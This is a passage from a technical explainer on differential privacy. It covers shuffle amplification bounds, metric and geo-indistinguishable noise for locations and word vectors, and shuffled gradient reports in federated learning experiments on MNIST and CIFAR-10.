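| Local ε | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4 (no amplification) | 0.96 | 0.15 |
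| 8 | 8 (no amplification) | 8 (no amplification) | 0.80 |

Murakami and colleagues restate the formula with the term 4/n outside the factor (e^ε₀ − 1), which lowers 0.96 to 0.95 and makes little difference elsewhere.

The formula has been proved only for a class of randomisers that includes randomised response with two or more possible answers and RAPPOR, the randomiser Google used in Chrome. Feldman and colleagues found an error in their original proof and published a correction. They conjecture that the formula holds in general, but this is an open problem. For randomisers not shown to be in the class, such as PrivUnit, a designer can use the 2020 theorem, whose central ε is about √2 times as large. The two-pass grid shuffle by Balle and colleagues has a weaker guarantee, with a proven exponent of 5ε₀/2 instead of ε₀/2. They also show that no proof could bring this exponent below ε₀.

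### The million yes/no answers

In the running example, a million people answer a yes/no question and the designer wants a central ε of 1. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula allows a local ε of about 8.7. Each device then has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of answering falsely, so the batch contains around 170 false answers. The standard deviation of the estimated count is √170, or about 13, compared with 960 under local privacy and 1.4 with a trusted collector.

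A δ of 10⁻⁶ is too large for a million people because it equals 1/n. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the local ε may be about 8.4, and the standard deviation rises to 15.

This accuracy comes with a weak local guarantee. If all the relays collude with the collector, an attacker who reads Alice's report will be wrong about her answer only one time in 6,000. Under local privacy at ε = 1, the attacker would be wrong 27% of the time.

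The closed formula is also conservative. Shvets (2026), in *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy*, derives the exact amount of noise required for a given ε and δ as the number of people grows and the expected number of false answers stays fixed. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 35 false answers instead of 170, so the standard deviation could be about 6. Because this is a limit for large n, a designer relying on the smaller figure would still have to compute the guarantee for the actual batch.

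Shvets also asks whether randomised response is the best way to count when each person sends one message. In the limit, it is the best if and only if the dataset that is hardest to protect needs no more noise than the dataset in which everybody answers no. Otherwise, a randomiser with four possible reports does slightly better. The certified example has a squared error of 1, against a little over 1.015 for randomised response, but its δ of 0.46 is too large for practical use. For any fixed ε above 0, the possible gain disappears as δ approaches 0, so there is little reason to use anything other than randomised response with one message per person and a sensible δ.

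### The number of participants has to be right

The n in these theorems counts only honest participants, and their number is hard to know in advance. If someone shares their report with the collector, the collector can remove it from the batch, so it no longer helps to hide Alice. Fake accounts don't help to hide her either. Murakami and colleagues cite estimates that 11% to 20% of accounts on the social network X are fake, and 43% during some elections.

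One answer is to choose the local ε assuming fewer honest participants. In the running example, if we assume that only half of the million participants are honest, the local ε has to drop to about 8.0, and the standard deviation rises from 13 to 18.

If the designer instead expects all million people to report and sets the local ε to 8.7, but only 100,000 report, the batch contains about 17 false answers and the exact calculation gives a central ε of about 2 instead of 1. The closed formula exaggerates the loss, since at this local ε it gives no amplification for fewer than about 685,000 people. That threshold comes from the proof technique, because 500,000 reports would still include about 85 false answers, more than the roughly 35 needed for a central ε of 1.

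### Sums with one message or several

Counting works well with one message because a yes/no answer fits in one bit. It is harder to sum numbers between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of the day each person spends online. Each device could round its number to 0 or 1 at random, reporting 1 with probability 0.3 if the number is 0.3, but over a million people the rounding alone adds an error of up to 500. Better one-message protocols exist, but Shvets notes that their squared error still grows as n^(1/3) for n people. For a million people, the typical error is about 10, up to a constant factor, whereas a trusted collector's error doesn't grow with n.

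Sending several messages per person removes this penalty. In Cheu and colleagues' protocol, each device encodes its number as r bits, so 0.3 becomes a string with about 30% ones. The device randomises every bit and sends each as a separate message. The rounding error falls to about √n/r, and the noise grows only with the logarithm of r. With r around ε√n, the total error is of order (1/ε)·log(n/δ). For a million people and ε = 1, that means roughly a thousand one-bit messages per person.

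Later protocols need only a handful of messages per person, each about as long as n written out in digits. They use a method for adding numbers from Yuval Ishai and colleagues. Each device adds a tiny share of noise to its number and splits the result into random pieces that add up to it. The shuffler mixes everyone's pieces, and so many groupings of the pieces are equally plausible that the collector learns almost nothing except the total. The shares of noise add up to roughly what a trusted collector would have added, so the error is of order 1/ε. Balle and colleagues note that protocols with three messages per person are strictly more powerful than those with one.

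The extra messages have two main drawbacks. If the shuffler colludes with the collector, the two can add Alice's pieces together and recover her number almost exactly, because her own share of the noise is tiny. With one message, she keeps at least a weak local guarantee. The shuffler must also hide which messages came from the same person, including clues such as messages that arrive together. *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* (Takagi and Liew, 2026) covers only the one-message case for this reason.

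Shuffling with one message per person can require exponentially more people than a trusted collector does. Cheu and colleagues prove this for a survey in which each person has d yes/no attributes and the collector wants to find one that is nearly the most common. A trusted collector needs a number of people proportional to log d, and a local protocol needs about d·log d.

### A better measure than the local ε

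Amplification formulas describe a randomiser only by its local ε, but other properties also affect privacy after shuffling. Randomised response with k possible answers, for example, hides people better as k grows, even at the same local ε. Gaussian noise has no finite local ε with δ = 0, because a report far out in the tail can be arbitrarily more likely from one person than from another, so the formula above does not apply to it. Feldman and colleagues extended their 2020 theorem to randomisers with a small local slack δ₀, but the central δ then grows by nδ₀. With a million people, keeping that term below 10⁻⁸ requires a δ₀ below 10⁻¹⁴.

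Takagi and Liew replace the local ε with a number they call the shuffle index,

χ = √γ / σ.

Here γ is the share of reports that belong to the blanket. To get σ, take the difference between the probabilities of a report under two possible inputs, divide it by the probability of that report under the blanket, and find the standard deviation over blanket reports. The index uses the pair of inputs that is easiest to tell apart. A large blanket and a small difference both make χ larger and the privacy after shuffling stronger. For large n and a δ of order 1/n, the central ε is about

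(1/χ) · √(ln n / n).

The blanket gives an upper limit on the central ε. Takagi and Liew also define a second version of the index that gives a lower limit. The two limits are equal for randomised response with three or more answers. For yes/no randomised response with a local ε of 4, a million people and δ = 10⁻⁶, they put the central ε between about 0.024 and 0.035, compared with 0.15 from the closed formula. The index also shows that Gaussian noise benefits from shuffling. In their experiment on estimating a distribution, Gaussian-family noise gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than randomisers with a finite local ε.

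These are approximations for large n. A guarantee for a particular batch requires an exact computation, and Takagi and Liew provide an algorithm for this with controlled error. The algorithm directly computes the blanket bound, which they call the best known general upper bound. *Hiding Among the Clones* and its successor are simpler to apply but give looser bounds, as *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) showed by comparing the two approaches.

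Shvets (2026), in *Fixed-Composition Shuffle Asymptotics in the Full-Support Gaussian Regime*, warns against treating the shuffled reports as independent draws from a population in which, say, 30% would say yes. The guarantee concerns a fixed dataset with exactly 300,000 yeses, so the reports vary less than they would with a random sample. In a three-answer example, this shortcut understated by 20% to 31% a measure of how well an attacker can tell neighbouring datasets apart.

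### Gradients

Training requires an average of vectors, and a single round of shuffling helps much less with this than with counting. Once the local parameter ε₀ is above 1, the squared error of a locally private average falls only as 1/ε₀, while the error of a count falls as e^(−ε₀/2). In the earlier example of one training step with a million parameters, a million people and ε = 1, shuffling allows an ε₀ of about 8 instead of 1. This reduces the squared error from 1 to about 0.12, up to the same constant factor. A trusted collector's squared error was 0.00002.

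Shuffling works better for vectors when there are many steps with a small ε each. By the amplification theorems and the composition rule, a hundred steps with a local ε of 1 each use up a total central ε of roughly 2, at a δ of about 2×10⁻⁸. Averaged over the hundred steps, the squared error of the noise is about 0.01, less than a tenth of the error of one step at a local ε of 8. The real privacy loss is smaller still, because converting each step to an (ε, δ) guarantee before adding up loosens the bound by a factor of about √ln(1/δ). Feldman and colleagues avoid this with Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that composes more precisely.

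However, a person who takes part in all hundred steps has a total local ε of 100, a guarantee too weak to protect them if the relays collude.

Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation*, analyze how accurate a single step of this kind can be. They consider unbiased protocols with one message per person and a very small central ε per step, between about 0.001 and 0.004 for a million people. As n grows, the accuracy of the best such protocol gets arbitrarily close to that of a trusted collector who adds Gaussian noise, provided the noise is large enough.

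PrivUnit is the best method under local privacy but not after shuffling, where its error in high dimensions exceeds the new lower limit by a constant factor. Takagi and Liew reach the limit with a simple alternative. Each device sends pure Gaussian noise with a fixed probability, and otherwise sends its vector plus Gaussian noise. The collector multiplies the average by a constant to correct for the reports that contain only noise. Sending pure noise would be wasteful under local privacy, but after shuffling that noise is part of the blanket.

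Sending several messages per person helps less with sums of vectors than with sums of single numbers. For single numbers, some multi-message protocols are more accurate than a trusted collector that adds Gaussian noise. Takagi and Liew know of no comparably efficient protocol that does this for vectors. One known protocol sums each coordinate separately, so each person sends at least one message per parameter in every step, which is millions of messages for a modest-sized model.

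### What shuffling cannot fix in one round

Some problems that are hard under local privacy stay hard with shuffling. *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation* showed this for parity functions. Shuffled histograms, however, are nearly as accurate as those from a trusted collector.

*On the Limits of Sparse Linear Model with Shuffled Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to everyday machine learning, in which the collector predicts a number from d features, only k of which matter. This is common in genetics, where there may be far more features than people. When everyone reports once, privacy adds error of the following order of magnitude.

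| | Error due to privacy |
|---|---|
| Trusted collector | k·log d / (nε) |
| Shuffled, one round | at least √(dk) / (nε) |
| Local, one round | at least √(dk·log d) / (√n·ε) |

Shuffling improves on local privacy by a factor of about √n, which is a thousand for a million people. But the factor of √d remains, because each person still randomises a record with d features without knowing which of them matter. With a trusted collector, finding the relevant features introduces only a factor of log d.

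With 10,000 features, ten of which matter, a million people and ε = 1, the lower bound on the error from privacy under shuffling is about 0.0003. The sampling error is about ten times as large, so the bound matters little here. The bound exceeds the sampling error only when the number of features, d, is greater than roughly nε²·log d, where n is the number of people. That requires many more features than people. The one-round protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose has an error from privacy √d times the bound, or about 0.03 for these numbers, which is larger than the sampling error. It is not known whether a better one-round protocol exists.

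A second round removes the factor √d if each person holds several records. In the first round, the devices use their own records to pick promising features, and the collector finds those that many people chose. In the second, the devices send only what the collector needs to estimate the effects of those few features. With m records per person, the error due to privacy is k/(n√m·ε), up to logarithmic factors. Zhang and colleagues prove that even a trusted collector who must protect all of a person's records could improve on their protocol by at most a factor of about log(d/k).

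## What the proofs say about distance-based privacy

Shuffling reduces the noise each device needs because people's reports hide one another, whereas metric privacy reduces it by no longer hiding large differences between values. The metric privacy bound for two values x and x′ is e^(ε·d(x, x′)), so the guarantee depends on the distance d as much as on ε.

Researchers had already used distances between inputs to check whether programs were differentially private, and to define fairness as treating similar people similarly. In 2013, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues studied the kinds of privacy that different distances provide. They require distances to satisfy the triangle inequality because two secrets that are each hard to tell apart from a third should also be hard to tell apart from each other. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues applied the idea to places on a map in *Geo-Indistinguishability*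 (2012), using straight-line distance.

Ordinary local privacy puts any two different values at distance 1, so a device must hide the difference between Paris and New York as thoroughly as the difference between two neighbouring cafés. That is too strict for someone who wants a list of nearby restaurants, because the service cannot find them using a report that barely depends on the user's location.

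### Hiding a location within 200 metres

A user of such a service can set the guarantee by choosing a radius and a level of protection within it. In an example from Andrés and colleagues, a person in a Paris café wants any two places within 200 metres of each other to produce the same report with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of 4. This requires 200ε = ln 4, so ε is about 0.0069 per metre. That value also determines the bound at every other distance.

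| Distance between two places | Largest ratio of probabilities | Highest certainty for an attacker who starts at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.4 | 59% |
| 200 m | 4 | 80% |
| 500 m | 32 | 97% |
| 2 km | 4^10, about a million | 99.9999% |

The report therefore hides which café the person is in, but not which part of Paris.

The last column assumes that the attacker has already narrowed the possibilities to two places. Andrés and colleagues prove a general version. If an attacker knows that the person is in an area where no two points are more than D apart, the report can change the probability the attacker assigns to any place in that area by at most a factor of e^(ε·D). If the area is small, the attacker learns little more. But an attacker who knows only that the person is at an airport somewhere in the world can work out which one from a rough location. Andrés and colleagues argue that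 no useful location service could prevent this.

### Adding noise to a point

To meet the guarantee, the phone reports a random point z near the true location x, with probability density

(ε²/2π) · e^(−ε·d(x, z)).

This is a two-dimensional version of the Laplace distribution. By the triangle inequality, the distances from z to x and to x′ differ by at most d(x, x′), so the probability densities at z for x and x′ differ by at most a factor of e^(ε·d(x, x′)), which proves privacy. The phone draws the point in three steps.

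1. It picks a direction uniformly at random.
2. It picks a distance r from the density ε²·r·e^(−ε·r). The factor r is there because a circle of larger radius has more points on it.
3. It reports the point at distance r from the true location in that direction.

The average displacement is 2/ε, which is about 289 metres in the example. About 95% of reports fall within 690 metres of the true location. To find restaurants within 300 metres of the user, the app can request all restaurants within 990 metres of the reported point and discard those that are too far away on the phone. Andrés and colleagues estimated that this would add 318 KB per request in Paris and 51 KB in Buenos Aires, where restaurants are sparser. The app has to fix the larger radius in advance, because a radius that depended on the true location would reveal something about it.

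Adding separate Laplace noise to the two map coordinates is simpler but doesn't satisfy the guarantee. If each coordinate's noise has scale 1/ε, the probability of the same report can differ by a factor of 7.1 between two places 200 metres apart on a diagonal, where the guarantee allows only 4. Rounding is a risk here too, because the points that a computer can produce become sparse far from the true location. Andrés and colleagues restrict reports to a fixed region and compensate with a little extra noise, which is negligible with standard 16-digit arithmetic.

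### Noise for word vectors

The same method works in any number of dimensions. Language software often represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, so that words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. To protect a vector with d coordinates, the device adds a noise vector z whose density is proportional to e^(−ε·‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. It picks a random direction for z by drawing d numbers from a bell curve and scaling the list to length 1. It then draws the length from a gamma distribution with mean d/ε and standard deviation √d/ε.

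The mean length of the noise grows with the dimension d because a larger share of the space lies far from the centre in many dimensions than in two. With d = 300 and ε = 10, the noise length has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *d_X-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, analyse the usual way of applying distance-based privacy to text. The device looks up a word's vector in a public model, adds noise, and outputs the vocabulary word nearest to the noisy vector. This last step cannot weaken the privacy guarantee because it only processes the already noisy vector. But the output is almost always either the original word or an unrelated one, and very rarely a close synonym.

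A random direction in 300 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so noise of length 30 moves the vector only about 1.7 towards or away from any particular word. The mechanism returns the original word unless the noise moves the vector more than halfway towards some other word. In these models a word's nearest neighbour is far away, and its hundredth nearest is only slightly farther. Noise large enough to change the word can therefore change it to any of a great many others, most of which are not synonyms.

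Asghar and colleagues compare this to adding noise to people's home states on a map of the United States. A resident of Kansas may well end up in a neighbouring state, but the noise usually moves a resident of Hawaii to a point in the Pacific where the nearest state is still Hawaii. The guarantee still holds, because Hawaii is far from every other state and the bound for distant values is weak, but in practice the resident gets less protection. This affects only a few isolated places on a map, but nearly every word is isolated in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

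### Choosing from a finite list

Instead of adding noise, a device can choose its report at random from a fixed list of candidates, favouring those close to the true value. This is the exponential mechanism. For a true value x, it reports candidate y with probability

e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2) / Σ e^(−ε·d(x, c)/2),

where the sum runs over all candidates c on the list.

Suppose a document states that Alice works for a company, and the list has three phrases: "works for" at distance 0 from the truth, "advises" at distance 0.2 and "is suing" at distance 0.7. With ε = 10, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.03. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 72%, 26% and 2%.

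The exponent is halved because the true value affects both a candidate's weight and the total of all the weights. Changing the true value from x to x′ changes each of these by at most a factor of e^(ε·d(x, x′)/2), so the candidate's probability changes by at most a factor of e^(ε·d(x, x′)). Noise on an unbounded map doesn't need the halving, because the total is the same wherever the person is. The same is true if all different values are at distance 1. The true value then has weight 1 and every other candidate has weight e^(−ε), which for a yes/no question is exactly randomised response.

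The list of candidate outputs must not depend on the secret. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (Fu, Ning and Hong, 2026) uses the exponential mechanism to disguise relationships in private documents before a language model searches them. A separate program proposes the candidate phrases using only the types of things the sentence connects, such as a person and an organisation. If the program started from the true relationship, a report could contain a phrase that would be impossible under another relationship, and then no finite ε would bound the privacy loss.

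The exponential mechanism isn't necessarily the most accurate choice. Imola, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues explain in *Balancing Utility and Scalability in Metric Differential Privacy* that linear programming can find the probabilities that keep reports closest to the truth on average for a given privacy guarantee. The difficulty is the program's size, since 1,000 places require a million probabilities and, written out in full, about a billion constraints, one for each report and each ordered pair of true places.

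### Why ε has units

In distance-based privacy, a value of ε is meaningful only with its unit. Andrés and colleagues point out that ε = 0.1 per metre is the same guarantee as ε = 100 per kilometre. In the café example, ε is 0.0069 per metre, or 6.9 per kilometre.

Distances between word vectors have no natural unit, which makes it easier to overlook that the privacy guarantee depends on their scale as well as on ε. If one language model's vectors are twice as long as another's but otherwise identical, all the distances double, and the same ε allows the square of the original probability ratio. Fu and colleagues therefore say that any value of ε must be reported with the distance and its scale. They scale their vectors to length 1 and halve the distances, so that no distance exceeds 1. Without the halving, the same mechanism would have half the reported ε.

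Multiplying the ε of a metric guarantee by the largest distance between any two possible values gives the corresponding local ε. For example, *Beyond Statistical Estimation* (2024) compares mechanisms on locations in a square with sides of length 2, whose opposite corners are 2√2 apart. To match a local ε of 1, it sets the metric ε to 1/(2√2).

| Data | Metric ε | Largest distance | Local ε |
|---|---|---|---|
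| Places in a city 10 km across | 6.9 per km | 10 km | 69 |
| Points in a square with sides of length 2 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Word vectors of length 1 | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| The same vectors and noise, distances halved | 150 | 1 | 150 |

Conversely, ordinary local privacy with ε = 1 across the whole city means ε = 0.1 per kilometre. The average displacement is then 20 kilometres, twice the width of the city.

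The converted local ε is a worst case, and in many dimensions few reports come close to it. For two opposite vectors of length 1 in 300 dimensions, a metric ε of 10 converts to a local ε of 20, which allows a report to be nearly 500 million times as likely under one vector as under the other. But the noise has length about 30 and is almost perpendicular to the line between the vectors, so the noisy point is about 30 from one and 30.07 from the other, and the typical ratio is only about 2. At a metric ε of 75, the noise has length about 4 and the typical ratio is above 10^15, so the corresponding local ε of 150 gives very little protection even for typical reports.

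This gap is one reason to use definitions that account for how likely each output is. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines metric privacy with Rényi differential privacy to analyse Gaussian noise in many dimensions.

Claims that metric privacy is more accurate also depend on the conversion. *Metric-based local differential privacy for statistical applications* (2018) compared metric and ordinary privacy on location data from the social network Gowalla and found metric privacy considerably more accurate at the same level of privacy. But an ordinary guarantee and a metric one can be equal only at one chosen distance. If they match at a short distance, the metric guarantee is weaker at longer distances, which explains part of its accuracy. *Beyond Statistical Estimation* matches them at the largest distance. This is stricter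 because the metric mechanism then meets the ordinary guarantee for every pair of values and protects nearby values better.

### Repeated reports and whole texts

Privacy losses add up under metric privacy too. *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (2018) notes that when several computations on the same data are each private under a different distance, their combination is private under the sum of those distances.

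Suppose the person in the café example sends a report from home on 100 evenings. The combined ε is 100 times larger, so the factor of 4 now applies within 2 metres instead of 200. An attacker can exploit this by averaging the reports. One report is typically about 350 metres from the true location (the root-mean-square error), but the average of 100 is about 35 metres from it, which may be enough to identify the building. Andrés and colleagues conclude that independent noise is suitable only for a small number of reports, and suggest that adding noise to a whole set of locations at once would work better.

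For text, the device usually randomises each word separately. For two texts with the same number of words, w₁ to w_m and w₁′ to w_m′, the bound is

e^(ε·[d(w₁, w₁′) + … + d(w_m, w_m′)]).

If the texts differ in only one word, only that word's distance counts. With ε = 10, replacing one diagnosis with another at distance 0.6 gives an exponent of 6, or a factor of about 400. If the message mentions the diagnosis five times, the exponent is 30 and the factor is about 10 trillion. For two 40-word messages that differ in every word, with word vectors of length 1, the exponent can reach 800.

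A per-word guarantee implies only a weak guarantee for a long document, and an even weaker one for a person who writes many of them. Imola, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri note in *Metric Differential Privacy at the User-Level* (2024) that earlier research mostly assumed each person contributes a single item. Their definition instead uses a distance between whole collections of items.

### When the distance is the secret

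Metric privacy assumes that large differences are harmless to reveal, but sometimes a person wants to hide a large difference. A guarantee that hides only the street somebody is on doesn't help a person who is in Paris after telling their employer they are at home in London, or a person who wants to hide a visit to a hospital 2 kilometres from home.

The same problem arises with text. Asghar and colleagues give a short example note about a patient named Maria Gonzalez, who has depression and attends weekly therapy. Randomisation at ε = 10 with 100-dimensional vectors changed the surname, street and diagnosis, but the note still described a patient called Maria, a clinic, a diagnosis and therapy.

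Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that what counts as sensitive depends on the situation, so a single privacy method for everything people type into a chatbot can give them a false sense of security. One of their imagined users is planning a marathon and worries about targeted advertising, while another summarises confidential company documents. It's hard to see how a single measure of distance between words could suit both.

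Defenders of metric privacy have three replies. The first is that some services require partial disclosure, since nobody can recommend nearby restaurants without knowing roughly where the customer is. This is convincing when a person asks for a recommendation, but less so when a company collects locations to train a model, because the people who supply the data get nothing in return for revealing their district.

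The second reply is to cap the distance. If every distance above some limit c counts as c, the capped distance still obeys the triangle inequality, and everyone has an ordinary local guarantee at least as strong as ε·c. As the first section explained, such a guarantee can require no extra noise for salaries held by a trusted collector. On a person's own device, it can greatly reduce accuracy, because all the limits on local privacy then apply.

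In a city 10 kilometres square, divided into cells 50 metres wide, the ε from the café example gives a local ε of 6.9 if distances are capped at 1 kilometre. If the phone uses the exponential mechanism, each cell more than a kilometre away has only 1/32 of the weight of the true cell, but there are nearly 39,000 of these distant cells. About 87% of reports therefore name a random one of them. A collector can correct for this when computing statistics about a million people, but a single report is usually too inaccurate to help someone find a nearby restaurant.

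The third reply is to choose a better distance. *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014) advises choosing one that fits the application and what privacy means there. *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020), for example, adapts the location guarantee to road networks. A designer could also define particular values as close because it matters that they are hard to tell apart, regardless of their distance on a map or in a language model.

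The triangle inequality limits how well a designer can hide one sensitive place without losing accuracy elsewhere. If a designer hides visits to a clinic by setting its distance to every other place to 0.1, any two other places are at most 0.2 apart. The outputs must then look nearly the same for every place on the map, and accuracy is close to that of ordinary local privacy. A designer can hide the clinic with little loss of accuracy only among a few chosen places.

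A privacy guarantee also depends on which values it compares. Fu and colleagues' guarantee compares two possible relationships between the same two parties, such as Alice working for a company and Alice suing it. Their mechanism sometimes deletes a relationship, which makes it harder to discover that Alice has any connection to the company. But the definition doesn't compare having a relationship with having none, so it puts no formal limit on what an attacker can learn about whether one exists.

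### Combining distance-based noise with shuffling

Shuffling greatly improves ordinary local privacy, but it often does much less for metric privacy. *Enhancing Metric Privacy With a Shuffler* (Athanasiou, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2025) studies sums and averages of whole numbers, and finds that simply shuffling reports from the standard metric method gives a negligible gain in privacy. That method usually adds only a little noise, so each report stays close to the true value. If one person is online for 23 hours a day and everyone else for about three, a report of 22 still stands out after the shuffler has removed the names.

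Wang, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling*, give a formula that shows when shuffling can help. As in the proofs about ordinary shuffling, what protects Alice is the number of other people whose reports could pass for hers. Suppose the attacker is trying to decide between two places for Alice. Let a be the exponent for those two places, and b the exponent for the greatest distance from either of them to anywhere else in the area. Each other person then provides a usable decoy with probability at least

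2 / (e^b + e^(b−a)).

In the café example, a = ln 4 for two places 200 metres apart. If nobody can be more than 500 metres from either place, e^b is 32 and the probability is 5%, so a million people provide about 50,000 decoys. The central ε for those two places then falls from 1.4 to about 0.02 at δ = 10⁻⁸. If people can be up to 2 kilometres away, e^b is about a million, and a million people provide 1.5 decoys on average. The formula assumes that everyone else is at the far end of the area. A real crowd would be more spread out, but the guarantee has to hold in this worst case.

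Athanasiou and colleagues get around the problem for sums by having each person send their number as separate bits, as in the protocol by Cheu and colleagues, so an unusually large number no longer arrives as a single conspicuous report. Of their three protocols, one uses randomised response and two use the standard metric noise. In experiments on synthetic data and real locations, all three were much more accurate than metric noise without a shuffler. The two based on metric noise did best, and one of them, SGDL-Shuffle, was as accurate as a trusted collector.

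These two protocols give the same guarantees when the shuffler is honest, and their accuracy is similar, but they differ greatly in how much protection remains if an attacker controls the shuffler.

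## Training experiments with noisy gradients

Researchers train neural networks to measure their accuracy after hundreds of noisy steps, because the proofs give only the size of the error in one average gradient.

### The training loop

The experiments all repeat the same loop. A server sends the current model to a group of devices. Each device computes a gradient on its own data, clips it, randomises it and sends back the result. The server averages the reports, corrects for the randomisation and moves the model a small step. Without the clipping and the noise, this is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

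Nearly all of these studies use the same public image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 of clothing, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs. Each collection has ten classes, so a model that guesses at random is right about 10% of the time.

Each report a person sends uses up some of their privacy. Suppose a designer allows each person a total local ε of 8 over 100 rounds. If everyone reports in every round and ε is divided evenly, each report gets 0.08. By the local formula for averaging gradients, each round's squared error is then 1,250 times that of a single average over everyone at ε = 8. If the server instead divides the people into 100 groups and questions each group once at ε = 8, each average comes from a hundredth of the people, and its squared error is only 100 times that of the single average. Questioning each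 person once is therefore much better, provided there are enough people. A dataset of 60,000 images is too small for this, so the experiments below use the same images repeatedly and let the total local ε grow.

### The 2020 Google study

In *Encode, Shuffle, Analyze Privacy Revisited*, Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2020) trained small image classifiers on shuffled gradient reports, with each image representing one person.

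1. The device clips its gradient to a maximum length L.
2. It stretches the gradient to exactly length L and sometimes reverses it. A gradient of half the maximum length keeps its direction with probability 75% and flips with probability 25%, so the result is still right on average.
3. It picks a direction v uniformly at random, without looking at the gradient.
4. If v points into the same half of space as the stretched gradient, the true answer is v. Otherwise it is the opposite of v. The device sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 87% at ε = 1.9, and the reverse of it the rest of the time.

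The last two steps are the half-sphere version of PrivUnit. The report contains one private bit, which gives the side on which the gradient lies. A device can therefore send that bit and a 128-bit random seed from which the server rebuilds v, for a total of 129 bits regardless of model size. A poor random generator would reduce accuracy but not privacy, because v doesn't depend on anyone's data.

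As in PrivUnit, the reports need scaling up to make the average come out right. Here the server does it, and for d parameters the factor is about

√(πd/2) · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is about 170 for 10,000 parameters at ε = 1.9. Averaging 10,000 such reports leaves noise about 1.7 times as long as the longest possible gradient, so every step is mostly noise. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction each round and largely cancels over many small steps, while the gradient changes direction slowly.

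The method needs very large batches, which small image collections cannot supply. Erlingsson and colleagues simulated them by having each device send up to five independent reports of the same gradient, and counted these as reports from different people when calculating privacy. This is a reasonable way to simulate a larger population, but a real person who sent five reports in one round would have a local ε of 9.5 for that round instead of 1.9.

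The table gives the accuracies with two reports per gradient, alongside the results of a trusted collector and of training without noise.

| Images | Central ε = 5 | Central ε = 10 | Central ε = 18 | Training until accuracy levels off | Trusted collector | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.8% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 95% | 98% at ε = 3 | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.3% | 74.3% | 76.4% | 78% | 86% at ε = 3 | 89% |
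| CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 63.9% | 65.6% | 70% | 73% at ε = 8 | 86% |

The study's headline accuracies of 95%, 78% and 70% come from runs that continued until accuracy levelled off. Erlingsson and colleagues report a local ε of about 1.9 per epoch (one pass over the data) for these runs. They assume that each epoch uses a separate shuffler and that an attacker can watch only one of them. If the collector colludes with all the shufflers, the privacy losses from all epochs add up. They do not report the number of epochs, so the total is unknown, but every ten epochs add about 19 to ε even if each device sends only one report per epoch.

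These runs had no central target either. Erlingsson and colleagues thought their central accounting was loose, so they did these runs to see how much accuracy could rise without a central target. In a separate comparison, they list central bounds of 27 for the digit and clothing models and 71.4 for the photographs, but they don't specify which runs these bounds apply to. A bound of 27 allows any output to be more than 500 billion times as likely with one person's data as with another's. The columns for ε = 5, 10 and 18 are therefore better evidence of what shuffling could achieve in 2020.

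The comparison with the trusted collector is slightly unfair to the shuffled method, because its ε covers replacing one record, while the trusted collector's covers adding or removing one. As the first section explained, this difference can double ε. But even if the shuffled method's ε of 10 on MNIST were counted as 5, its 92% accuracy would be well below the trusted collector's 98% at ε = 3.

For the photographs, Erlingsson and colleagues first trained the network without noise on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. They then retrained only the last layer, about 10,000 parameters, with noisy reports from CIFAR-10. The 70% result therefore measures how well noisy reports can adapt an already trained network to new classes. Abadi and colleagues, whose 2016 result is the 73% in the table, also started from CIFAR-100. Any progress in central training since then would widen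 the gap.

Larger batches helped only when the privacy budget was large. With five reports per gradient, accuracy on MNIST was 80.5% at ε = 5, worse than with two reports, but 93.9% at ε = 18. A larger batch hides each report among more others, but it also makes any given person more likely to be included. Together, these effects make the central ε depend roughly on the total number of reports used in training. A designer can divide that total into many noisy steps or fewer, less noisy ones, but with a small budget the second option leaves too few steps.

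Erlingsson and colleagues also prove that for convex problems such as logistic regression, where the training error has no misleading local minima, the shuffled loop matches the best accuracy possible with a trusted collector, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem uses about n/(ln n)² training rounds for n people, and everyone reports in every round. With a million people, each person sends about 5,200 reports, so a local ε of 1 per report adds up to a total local ε of about 5,200 per person.

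### Many records on each device

In the Google study each person holds one image, while a real phone may hold thousands. Girgis, Data and colleagues (2020), in *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning*, designed a method in which a random fraction of the clients (the participating devices) takes part in each round, and each client uses a random few of its records. This sampling strengthens privacy by itself. If each person takes part with probability q, a central guarantee of ε for the participants becomes

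ln(1 + q·(e^ε − 1))

for everybody. With q = 1% and ε = 1, that is about 0.017. The gain exists only while the attacker cannot tell who took part. It also requires a truly random choice, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that real systems choose phones by availability, energy use and time of day, which their analysis leaves out.

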